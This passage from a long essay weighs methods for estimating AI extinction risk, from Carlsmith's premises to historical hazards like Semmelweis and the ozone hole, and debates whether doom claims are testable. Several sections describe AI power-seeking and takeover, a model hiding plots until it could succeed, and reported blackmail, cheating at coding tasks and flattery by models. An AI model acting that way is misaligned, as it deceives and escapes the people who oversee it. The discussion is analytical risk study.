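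Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that part of the effect comes from people moving the missing causes to other branches. Someone who thinks of a faulty ignition and sees no branch for it might reasonably count it as engine trouble, so the error is smaller than it first appears. But experiments without missing branches show a similar pattern. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58 percent. When other people judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, their answers added up to 73 percent.

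A critic of AI risk who has refuted every pathway on a list should therefore suspect that they are giving too little weight to pathways nobody has named. People who worry about AI have reason to be cautious too, because a website that lists eight kinds of AI danger may raise readers' estimates of the total risk just by listing them, even if the readers already knew about all eight.

### Too far-fetched or too vague

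Someone who worries about AI can lose the argument whatever level of detail they choose. If they say only that AI might wipe out humanity, a critic may object, as Andrew Ng did, that the claim is too vague. If they respond with a scenario as detailed as *AI 2027*, a critic can reply that so many specific events are very unlikely to happen in that order.

The second reply is fair if the writer offers the story as a forecast, and it is also fair to call a story far-fetched because of one weak step. But the improbability of one story is a poor reason to think its outcome improbable. It is sensible to lock a house even though any exact account of how a burglar will enter it next year, including the date and the window, is almost certainly false.

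A critic can fairly call a claim too vague if nobody could tell whether it had come true. "AI will be a disaster for humanity" is vague in this way, because people would disagree about what counts as a disaster. "AI will cause the death of every human being by 2100" is clear about the outcome, though it doesn't say how that would happen. A critic can still fairly ask for reasons to believe it, but can't consistently give a particular story of extinction a probability of 5 percent and extinction in general 2 percent.

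Forecasters can use a story only to show that a catastrophe is possible, and estimate the probability of catastrophe from a few broad steps that many stories share.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, took this approach. His report was one of the papers that readers sent to Tyler Cowen. Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered only catastrophes by 2070 in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. He was concerned with systems that are better than the best people at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, can make plans, and understand what power would let them do. He gave each of six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The last column of this table shows how many of 1,000 possible futures remain after each premise:

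| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones are true | Futures remaining |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost by 2070 | 65% | 650 |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 520 |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 208 |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 135 |
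| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 54 |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

The result is about 5 percent. Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He assigned the third premise only 40 percent because ordinary testing might reveal many problems before anyone uses the systems, even though developers select systems by their behaviour and don't directly control their aims. He assigned the fifth 40 percent because $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a world that had suffered that much damage might finally respond effectively.

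He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly." When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. He also felt that the scenario was "a very specific way things could go," and that such scenarios are usually wrong. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. AI has advanced quickly since then, and a reader who now treats the first two premises as certain but keeps his other figures would also get about 10 percent.

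Twelve reviewers gave their own overall estimates, ranging from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. Seven were below Carlsmith's 5 percent. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, assigning a probability of 0.1 percent to the third premise and 0.5 percent to the fifth.

### Multiplying middling guesses

Soares (2021), who gave the highest overall probability, argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's method tends to produce low answers whatever the subject. A person who is unsure about a premise will usually say something near 50 percent. Six such answers multiply to about 1.6 percent and three multiply to 12.5 percent, so the result depends largely on how many steps the writer chose. Critics call this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

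Soares takes his example of the error from the forecaster Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and calculated that a 50 percent chance at each would give him about a 2 percent chance overall. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2 percent was wrong, but the reasoning was flawed because a candidate who survives the first stages is probably a better campaigner than people thought, so his chances at the later stages should go up.

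Multiplying the average chances of passing each stage can greatly underestimate the chance of passing them all, because passing one stage can make passing the next more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate facing six stages is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 percent chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10 percent chance. The chance of passing the first stage is 50 percent. Most candidates who pass it are strong, so their chance of passing the second is 82 percent. The chance of passing all six is about 27 percent, while multiplying 50 percent together six times gives only 1.6 percent.

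The competence of governments and companies might link some of the premises in Carlsmith's argument in the same way. If they have already let AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage, they may well be too incompetent to stop what comes next. Carlsmith agreed that some of his premises could be linked like this, but he saw little direct connection between how hard it is to make AI safe and how soon powerful AI arrives. The best link he could suggest between those two was that Yudkowsky might be right about AI in general, which would be a reason to raise several of the probabilities together.

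He also replied that some claims do need many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. Putting an argument in fewer steps can hide how much it assumes. He had already tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which also came to about 5 percent. That isn't an independent check, because he chose the numbers to be consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

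The number of steps seems to have affected the reviewers' estimates. Soares got 77 percent from three premises and 69 percent from quick guesses at all six, although he was trying to avoid the error. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. Some of these gaps may come from catastrophes that fit the overall question but not every premise.

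The complaint about framing is also about which outcome is broken into steps. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a model like Carlsmith's conjunctive because the catastrophe happens only if all its conditions hold. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. In his example, it requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take safety seriously and are good at it. Someone who gives these requirements probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent gets a 22.5 percent chance of survival.

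Carlsmith answered that humanity might not need all three to survive. For instance, a mediocre research community could solve the problem if it were easy, or a good one could solve it in under 20 years. This objection to the 22.5 percent is sound and has the same form as Soares's objection to the 5 percent, since both calculations treat a list as complete when it may not be.

Another reviewer, Eli Lifland, wanted readers to think about survival the way players think about winning a board game, by looking for a secure position to reach. Carlsmith's premises tend to lead readers to picture one dangerous system and ask whether it will succeed. In a secure world, no developer would release such a system. If 20 developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one did would be 64 percent. Carlsmith agreed that this kind of security matters, but thought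 that a full account of a good future would raise too many other questions, such as how people might misuse AI that works as intended.

### Asking how humanity survives

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask optimists to explain how humanity would survive, rather than asking pessimists to explain how AI would destroy it. They consider four ways. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems are built, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity (the alignment story), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (the oversight story).

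Each story has its own difficulty. A scientific barrier would have to hold despite the money and talent going into AI. A ban would need the whole world's agreement, even though each country could gain by breaking it. AI systems might compete with people for resources or resist being controlled. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly, because Cappelen and colleagues are asking about the next few thousand years. Even a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year would leave only a 37 percent chance of surviving for 1,000 years.

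The paper treats the stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough for humanity to survive. For each layer, the reader estimates the chance that it works if the earlier ones have failed. One hypothetical reader in the paper gives scientific barriers 10 percent, a ban 20 percent, alignment 50 percent and oversight 40 percent. Out of 1,000 futures, scientific barriers stop AI in 100, leaving 900. A ban works in 180 of those, leaving 720. Alignment works in half of those, leaving 360, and oversight works in 144 of those. Humanity does not survive in the remaining 216, or 21.6 percent.

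Other answers give wildly different totals. With 90 percent for every story, the risk is 1 in 10,000. With 50 percent it is 6.25 percent, and with 10 percent it is about 66 percent. A hesitant pessimist who puts each story between 5 and 25 percent gets a risk between about 32 and 81 percent. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24 percent, which is 0.75 to the fifth power instead of the fourth.)

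Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 percent. Suppose someone gives an 80 percent chance that science or a ban stops extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5 percent, that person must also be more than 75 percent confident in alignment or oversight. The arithmetic is correct, but many optimists would readily accept that requirement. An engineer who thinks nobody will buy AI that its makers can't control might be 90 percent confident, which would bring the risk down to 2 percent. The calculation can't show that the engineer is wrong, but it does identify confidence in alignment or oversight as the belief the engineer has to defend.

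The Freethink professor wanted people who assert the risk to explain how humanity would die, while *AI Survival Stories* places the burden on people who deny the risk to explain how humanity would survive. People who can't give either explanation are in much the same position, and neither rule is evidence about how probable the catastrophe is.

Critics questioned the paper's numbers and its list. Rory Svarc defended alignment by pointing out that countries seldom destroy each other even though their goals conflict. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that fear of retaliation restrains countries only while their powers are roughly comparable, and that people may have little they can use to threaten a superintelligent system. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred thought rapid job losses could create support for a ban. Cappelen and his co-authors replied that unrest over automation has usually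 only delayed it, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They added that angry workers in one country would have little influence on AI policy in another.

Leonard Dung raised the more basic problem that the four stories may leave out ways to survive, such as a world with many superhuman AI systems in which the well-behaved ones restrain the rest. If so, the calculation gives an upper limit on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this in principle and were happy to add Dung's example as a fifth story, but they doubted they had overestimated the risk by much. They compared their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons the friend might stay away. If the friend doesn't come, the reason will probably be on the list.

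People know much more about why guests miss parties than about the arrival of superhuman AI, which nobody has yet lived through. Even in the fault-tree experiments, where people knew something about cars, they gave too little weight to the causes missing from their diagram. So an estimate based on the four stories may well overstate the risk by more than Cappelen and colleagues expect. For the same reason, the percentage point or two that Carlsmith considered adding for scenarios outside his premises may be too small.

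### Why the totals differ

Carlsmith's estimate and the one in *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and colleagues, partly measure different things. Carlsmith stops at 2070 and counts only catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power. *AI Survival Stories* covers thousands of years and includes attacks by terrorists who use AI. It also leaves out cases in which AI systems rule politically but let people run their own lives, which Carlsmith might count as disempowerment.

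Even for the same event and period, the two methods could give different totals without either being mistaken. Take 1,000 futures, again with invented numbers. Catastrophe follows Carlsmith's chain in 50 of them and happens in some other way in 100. Humanity survives in the remaining 850, in 700 through one of the four survival stories and in 150 for a reason nobody has listed. The true probability of catastrophe is therefore 15 percent. Carlsmith's method gives a lower limit of 5 percent because it counts only the 50 catastrophes that follow his chain. The survival method gives an upper limit of 30 percent because it counts all 300 futures outside the four stories as catastrophes.

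Guesses near the middle of the scale add another difference. Here is the risk that each breakdown gives to a person who answers "50 percent" to every question, including one from *The Economics of p(doom)* that adds together two routes to catastrophe:

| Breakdown | When catastrophe happens | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | All six are true | 1.6% |
| Four survival stories | All four fail | 6.25% |
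| Carlsmith's three premises | All three are true | 12.5% |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Powerful AI arrives and takes over, and either of two further things goes wrong | 18.75% |
| Soares's three requirements for survival | Any one is missing | 87.5% |

*AI Survival Stories* is framed around survival but still makes catastrophe depend on a series of failures, so its total for this person is much closer to Carlsmith's than to Soares's.

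A critic who gets a tiny probability of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a pathway should also list what survival requires and multiply those probabilities. If the first method gives a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and the second gives a 20 percent chance of survival, the estimates contradict each other unless most of the probability lies in futures that neither list includes.

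## Past hazards judged before their mechanism was known

People in other fields have also had to judge hazards before anyone could explain how they caused harm. Doctors and scientists in that position usually ask for a mechanism, the chain of physical, chemical or biological processes that links a cause to its effect. Philosophers of medicine have argued for years about this demand, which resembles the request for a pathway from AI to extinction.

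### What medicine asks for

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that medical researchers normally need two kinds of evidence to establish that one thing causes another. They need a correlation, such as a higher rate of lung cancer among smokers, and a mechanism that could account for it, such as the damage smoke does to lung cells. Other philosophers call this the Russo–Williamson thesis. A correlation isn't enough by itself because it can have many explanations. For example, drownings rise along with ice-cream sales because hot weather increases both, and nobody can describe how ice cream would cause drowning. A mechanism isn't enough by itself either, because some other process may cancel its effect.

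Critics reply that good statistics are sometimes enough. For some 70 years, doctors knew that aspirin relieves pain but not how, until the pharmacologist John Vane explained it in 1971. Defenders can weaken the thesis to allow for such cases, for instance by requiring only evidence that some mechanism exists. But Wilde (2022), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, argues that they would then have to give up their favoured account of how causal claims explain things, while keeping the thesis strong would mean denying a plausible counterexample.

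Even the strong thesis would not support the objection to AI risk as people usually state it. Russo and Williamson asked when researchers may treat a cause as established, and a doctor can take a suspected cause seriously long before then.

In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that something in the environment causes a disease. They include the strength of the correlation, whether different studies agree, and whether more exposure brings more disease. The sixth is plausibility, or whether the supposed cause makes biological sense. Hill thought plausibility was helpful but that nobody could insist on it, because it depends on what biologists know at the time. He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous to blame typhus on the vermin found on the sick, although lice do spread the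 disease.

### Semmelweis and childbed fever

Historians have corrected much of the popular story about the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. In that story, he proved in the 1840s that hand washing saves mothers' lives, and his colleagues rejected the proof because he couldn't explain why it worked.

Semmelweis worked at Vienna's maternity hospital, which had one clinic for training doctors and another for training midwives. From 1840 to 1846, 98.4 mothers died per 1,000 births in the doctors' clinic and 36.2 in the midwives' clinic, nearly all from childbed fever, according to the historian Irvine Loudon's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis' studies of death in childbirth* in the James Lind Library. The hospital assigned women to the clinics on alternate days, so differences between the women couldn't explain the gap. The student midwives did no dissections, but the medical students began each day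 by dissecting women who had died of the fever, then examined women in labour without washing their hands.

In May 1847 Semmelweis made the students wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The next year, 12.7 mothers died per 1,000 births in the doctors' clinic, slightly fewer than the 13.3 in the midwives' clinic.

Nobody yet knew that bacteria cause disease, but Semmelweis proposed a mechanism. He thought that decaying animal matter passed from the students' hands into the mother's blood. *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* (Scholl, 2012) describes nine experiments in which Semmelweis tested this by putting pus and similar fluids into the uteruses of rabbits. The rabbits died with signs much like those of childbed fever. But the experiments were crude, because he used large amounts of fluid, whereas hands would carry only traces, and he apparently had no untreated rabbits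 for comparison. Some opponents also doubted that the matter could get from a healthy uterus into the blood.

Scholars disagree about why so many doctors rejected Semmelweis's conclusions. According to Uppsala University's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?* (2025), the evidence was good but did not fit the accepted way of thinking. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, give a different reason, based on an 1850 French medical editorial. Its writer had seen the death rates but thought something other than hand washing might have lowered them, because epidemics of childbed fever come and go. Semmelweis's chief, Johann Klein, made the same objection.

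The objection was fair at first. In the first three months of 1847, before anyone had to wash their hands, the monthly death rate in the doctors' clinic was already low, at between 1 and 4 percent. It then jumped to about 17 percent in April and May, and the first published report gave those two months as the period before washing. Deaths had also fallen in the midwives' clinic by 1848, so the students' handwashing probably wasn't the only cause of the improvement. But a general lull in the epidemic would not explain why the large gap between the clinics had closed.

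Some doctors adopted the chlorine washing without accepting the theory. Semmelweis's larger claim was that every case of childbed fever has the same necessary cause. K. Codell Carter finds, in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the rise of germ theory*, that writers who understood this claim rejected it, while others ignored it and thought they agreed with him because they approved of the washing. Loudon puts part of the blame on Semmelweis himself, who waited 13 years to publish his book and filled it with attacks on his critics, but *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* calls this explanation a myth.

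Obstetricians didn't routinely use antiseptics until the 1880s. By then scientists had discovered the role of bacteria, and Joseph Lister, who had drawn on Louis Pasteur's work and never heard of Semmelweis, had made antiseptics standard in surgery. So a convincing mechanism seems to have helped change what doctors did. But the lack of one in 1847 was hardly any evidence against Semmelweis, because doctors who didn't know that bacteria caused disease would have failed to find the true mechanism even if he was right.

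### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed any ozone loss due to them.

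Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole* recounts that a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences suggested the world would lose 5–9 percent of its ozone over 100 years if CFC use kept growing. Three years later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that ozone over Antarctica in October had already fallen by about 30 percent. The loss happened only in spring, and in the lower stratosphere, where no study had predicted that more chlorine would have much effect.

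The missing part of the mechanism was a set of chemical reactions on cloud particles. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is locked up in compounds that don't attack ozone. Clouds form there in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, and reactions on their particles convert these compounds into forms that release active chlorine when the sun returns. According to NOAA's *Discovering the Cause of the Ozone Hole*, few atmospheric scientists had studied reactions of this kind, so the hole surprised them. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986. Research flights over Antarctica in 1987 provided definitive evidence, according to RealClimate. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs, in September 1987. Physics Today's *Ozone depletion at the poles* reports that the researchers did not present their full results until May 1988.

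The pathway Molina and Rowland had described was also real. Solomon (1999) reports that it had destroyed about 10 percent of the ozone about 40 kilometres up, as predicted. But over Antarctica, about half of all the ozone was disappearing each September. Anyone who judged CFCs in 1982 by that pathway alone would have badly underestimated their danger.

People who worry about AI can cite ozone depletion as a case in which most of the damage came through a pathway no one had identified beforehand. But the case also supports people who ask for a specific pathway. Molina and Rowland had published one, other chemists could check its reactions in a laboratory, and the American government acted on it before anyone had seen the harm. The unforeseen pathway began with the same chlorine, so limiting CFCs protected against both. No pathway from AI to extinction is nearly as easy to check.

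### Three Mile Island

Nuclear engineers have tried harder than most people to list every way an accident could happen. American regulators at first required designers to guard against a set of "credible" accidents. The most feared was a large pipe break that would quickly drain the reactor's cooling water. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, proposed calculating the probability of disaster from chains of small malfunctions and mistakes. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) recounts that the company couldn't get realistic figures, partly because its staff struggled to imagine all the possible paths to failure.

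A team of more than 50 people tried again, using fault trees like the car diagram in Fischhoff's experiments. Their study, WASH-1400, appeared in 1975 and found that small coolant leaks were a more important danger than large ones. Reviewers praised its methods but concluded that it understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

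Two months later, a small leak led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. After the pumps in a cooling system failed, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They also concluded from another instrument that there was too much water in the system. They therefore cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which uncovered the core. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if they had left the emergency supply alone.

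WASH-1400 had not predicted this sequence. It covered a different design of pressurized-water reactor and left out the possibility that operators might misread an instrument and turn off water the reactor needed. But it correctly identified the type of accident and predicted that the plant's containment would hold in most of the radioactive material. The President's Commission concluded from the study's figures that such an accident "should have been expected" within the 400 or more reactor-years that American plants had accumulated by then.

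A more direct warning came in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there also interfered with the emergency water supply. The reactor was at only 9 percent power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have damaged the fuel. Neither the company nor the NRC told other plants what their operators should do.

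It was right to worry about small leaks before an engineer had described the exact sequence of events, because the broad category was enough to show where to look. But the team found that category by tracing many specific sequences, using failure rates for valves and pumps. People estimating the risk from AI have far less data of that kind.

### Power lines and cancer

The lack of a known mechanism has counted against the claim that power lines cause cancer. In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children in Denver who had died of cancer were two to three times as likely as other children to have lived near certain arrangements of electrical wiring. The National Academies' 1997 *Epidemiology* chapter reviewed the many studies that followed and found about 1.5 times as much childhood leukaemia in homes whose nearby wiring suggested strong magnetic fields, a statistically significant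 excess.

Nobody could explain how the alternating magnetic fields in homes would cause leukaemia. They carry far too little energy to damage DNA directly. Even in the most exposed homes, they are usually more than 100 times weaker than the Earth's magnetic field, although the Earth's field is steady. Biology Pages' *Do Magnetic Fields Cause Cancer?* applies criteria like Hill's to a study that measured the fields in children's homes. The study found a possible increase in leukaemia at 0.4 to 0.5 microtesla but none above 0.5, whereas a real cause would usually do more harm at higher doses.

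EPRI's *Update on Childhood Leukemia Research* cites the lack of a known mechanism as one reason for serious doubt that magnetic fields from power lines cause childhood leukaemia. It also cites the fields' failure to cause leukaemia in laboratory animals. EPRI is the electricity industry's research institute, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Microwave News quotes the Swedish epidemiologist Anders Ahlbom, who called the evidence linking the fields to childhood leukaemia "rather strong and consistent," but saw no point in further population studies until somebody knows how the fields could cause cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency has classed the fields as "possibly carcinogenic" since 2002.

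The lack of a known mechanism is much better evidence against harm from magnetic fields than it was against Semmelweis. Physicists understand these fields very well, and biologists have spent decades exposing cells and animals to them and looking for changes. Those experiments would probably have found a strong effect. Critics of AI risk can't point to a similarly thorough search for a pathway to extinction, because nobody can experiment on systems that don't exist yet.

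### How often early warnings come true

These four cases can't show how often a warning without a mechanism turns out to be right. The best-known study of many warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The agency asked experts on hazards such as asbestos and overfishing when the first warnings came, what people did about them and what it cost. A second volume in 2013 added about 20 more studies, on hazards including leaded petrol, mercury and tobacco smoke. In most of the cases, people had ignored a warning that proved correct.

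Meynen (2013), in *Late lessons from early warnings*, calls the project a must-read but finds its conclusions soft and dislikes the division of hazards into separate chapters. Other critics, according to Cambridge Network, think the precaution it favours is a crude way of stopping new technologies. How the agency chose its cases is a more serious problem for anyone estimating how reliable warnings are.

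The agency did look for false alarms in 2001. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency found none strong enough to include, though it suggested the millennium bug as a future candidate. The bug is hard to classify because computers mostly kept working on January 1, 2000, but companies and governments had spent huge sums fixing them. The lack of widespread failures could mean either that the danger was small or that the repairs worked.

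The 2013 volume included a chapter on the subject, the European Environment Agency's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). Its authors examined 88 supposed false alarms and accepted only four, which were the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. This doesn't mean that the other 84 warnings were right. In some of those cases the danger was real, but in others scientists were still unsure or governments had never acted. The last group matters because, as the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons II Chapter 1 Introduction* explains, a false alarm had to be one that governments had regulated. A warning that everybody ignored and that came to nothing would not count:

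| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments acted** | The harm may never appear, so the success is hard to prove | Counted as a false alarm |
| **Governments did not act** | The subject of most of the case studies | Usually forgotten |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people issue 1,000 warnings and 50 of them are right. Historians write about 40 of those 50, because many people died, and about only 10 of the 950 that were wrong. In the histories, 80 percent of the warnings came true, although only 5 percent of all the warnings did.

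Most doctors had forgotten Semmelweis until 1887, when, according to Loudon, a Hungarian doctor's paper began an extraordinary revival of his reputation. By then, doctors could explain his results by bacteria. If childbed fever had turned out to have nothing to do with doctors' hands, few people today would know his name, just as few know the names of other nineteenth-century doctors who blamed the fever on something harmless.

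Critics of AI risk can't simply use the 5 percent figure either, because nobody has counted the forgotten warnings. A fair test would take warnings in the order people made them, such as every new hazard a particular journal reported in 1970, and check how each turned out. Researchers could also record at the start whether anyone had proposed a mechanism for each hazard, then compare how often warnings with and without one proved correct.

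### Harm that people can observe first

In most of these cases, people didn't know the full mechanism but had already observed something that needed explaining. Semmelweis had counted the mothers who died, Wertheimer and Leeper had compared children's homes, and Farman's team had measured the loss of ozone. A similar failure had occurred at Davis-Besse before the Three Mile Island accident. But if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to look for the mechanism afterwards.

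Semmelweis lacked the strong evidence of a mechanism that Russo and Williamson ask for, but he had the other kind of evidence they require, a large difference in death rates that almost disappeared when he intervened. Someone who predicts extinction from AI without a pathway has no past extinctions from AI to point to instead, which weakens the comparison with Semmelweis. On this point the prediction is also weaker than the case against power lines, where there was at least a correlation.

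The lack of any record of AI causing human extinction is not reassuring. A hospital with a dangerous practice will accumulate deaths, and someone may eventually notice the pattern. But people can have no earlier human extinction to study, so they should expect to find no such record whether or not the danger from AI is real.

CFCs before 1985 are the closest of these cases to AI, because people took the danger seriously before anyone had observed the harm, but those people could already describe a mechanism. Anyone arguing from history that a hazard deserves attention without observed harm or a stated mechanism would need examples of hazards that people correctly feared before they had either.

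## Whether a risk without a stated pathway can be tested

People can't test a prediction of human extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true, so they have to check for something that should happen earlier if the prediction is right. A stated pathway implies earlier events of this kind. For example, anyone who expects AI to kill everyone with an engineered disease should also expect AI systems to become good at designing pathogens first, and other people can check whether they do. A prediction that AI will kill everyone, with no stated method or date, may not imply anything that other people can check.

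The explanatory version of the objection is strongest in this form. Its defenders can ask for a single observation that would be evidence against the risk, rather than a full account of how the catastrophe would happen. The observation must be possible before the catastrophe. If there is no such observation, research could not bring a believer and a sceptic closer together.

### A theory that fits whatever happens

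*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in whether the charge is right.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict what will happen if companies build superintelligent AI with something like today's training methods. Barnett and colleagues therefore looked for evidence from models that companies have already trained that way. In the chapter containing Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument, Barnett and colleagues found an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company that trains an AI called Mink, but practically no research on real models. They want a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems,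 and they call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable." They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence.

As evidence, the book's online appendix lists six kinds of misbehaviour by real models, including blackmail, cheating at coding tasks, extreme flattery, and choosing to kill a person in a hypothetical scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares think "alien drives" would produce just this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the list fits human-like motives better. They add that such behaviour is rare. They think the theory most naturally predicts that AI would plot to kill everyone, yet the millions of people who use AI every day, often giving it new tools, "rarely, if ever" catch it doing so.

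Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's good behaviour is poor evidence of what it is really after, because developers train it over and over until it says friendly things. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, but they say nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

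The comparison works because people have long experience of coworkers and know that poisoners are very rare, but nobody has similar experience of highly capable AI. A closer parallel is a job applicant who has been coached for months to give the answers an interviewer likes. Her good answers would be weak evidence of her character, but no reason to think she was dishonest.

Barnett and colleagues also dispute the theory's central analogy, which compares AI training to evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would love ice cream, and that the drives AI develops in training will be just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They think training is more like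 the way a child learns, in that someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

Barnett and colleagues complain both that the evidence contradicts the theory and that no evidence could, and these complaints seem to conflict. They can answer that the most natural reading of the theory has failed and that Yudkowsky and Soares have retreated to one that nobody can test. According to Barnett and colleagues, the two men didn't foresee language models, or that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly, but have always said afterwards that the results fitted their views.

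### Evidence that can count both ways

Probability theory has a rule that bears on this dispute. Someone's estimate before a test must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is. Let M be the discovery of serious misbehaviour in a test and R, as before, the claim that the risk is real. Then:

P(R) = P(M) × P(R|M) + P(not M) × P(R|not M)

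If finding misbehaviour in a test would raise the estimated probability that the risk is real, finding none must lower it. Suppose the estimate starts at 10 percent, and a test would find misbehaviour in 80 percent of cases where the risk is real and 40 percent of cases where it isn't. Misbehaviour would raise the estimate to about 18 percent, and a clean result would lower it to about 4 percent.

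Yudkowsky and Soares treat the six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence for their view, so they must accept that finding none of them in models would have been at least weak evidence against it. The same rule is a problem for Barnett and colleagues. Language models learn from human writing, and people have done nearly every harmful thing an AI system might do, including plotting to seize power and to exterminate whole populations. If Barnett and colleagues would call any such act human-like, no misbehaviour could count as evidence of alien drives, and their view would be hard to test.

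One reader of the essay thought the argument about alien drives missed the point, because people's preferences differ too. The reader expected that a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, probably out of selfishness. On this view, a drive to blackmail is worrying wherever it comes from.

Another reader argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so a sound argument that it will appear should be reason enough for concern, even without experiments. The reader complained that when researchers do produce the behaviour in current models, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* thinks many sceptics doubt that such abstract arguments are evidence at all. That doubt goes too far, since a valid argument deserves as much confidence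 as its premises together do. But several of the premises here are about what training does to AI systems, which researchers can investigate.

The second reader is right about timing. An AI system that wanted power and could judge its chances would wait, so both sides should expect to find no plots today. But a system would probably become able to plot before it became good at hiding its plots, and during that period people should catch some clumsy attempts. If AI systems become excellent at long-range strategy and investigators with full access to their records still find no attempts, Yudkowsky and Soares should lower their estimate of the risk.

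They do not expect such a period to help much, because they think engineers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and those ideas must then work the first time on a system that could. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a large middle ground between the two. Microsoft, they argue, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and AI systems will pass through a similar stage in which people can still find and fix their faults. They point out that OpenAI's models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw problems and corrected them.

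Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if people enslaved baby dragons, it would hardly matter how slowly the dragons grew, because the adults would eventually join together and kill their masters. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows how dragons would behave. The underlying disagreement is about whether a correction that works on one generation of AI will keep working on a stronger one, which developers can check each time they release a new model.

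### Regression to the inscrutable

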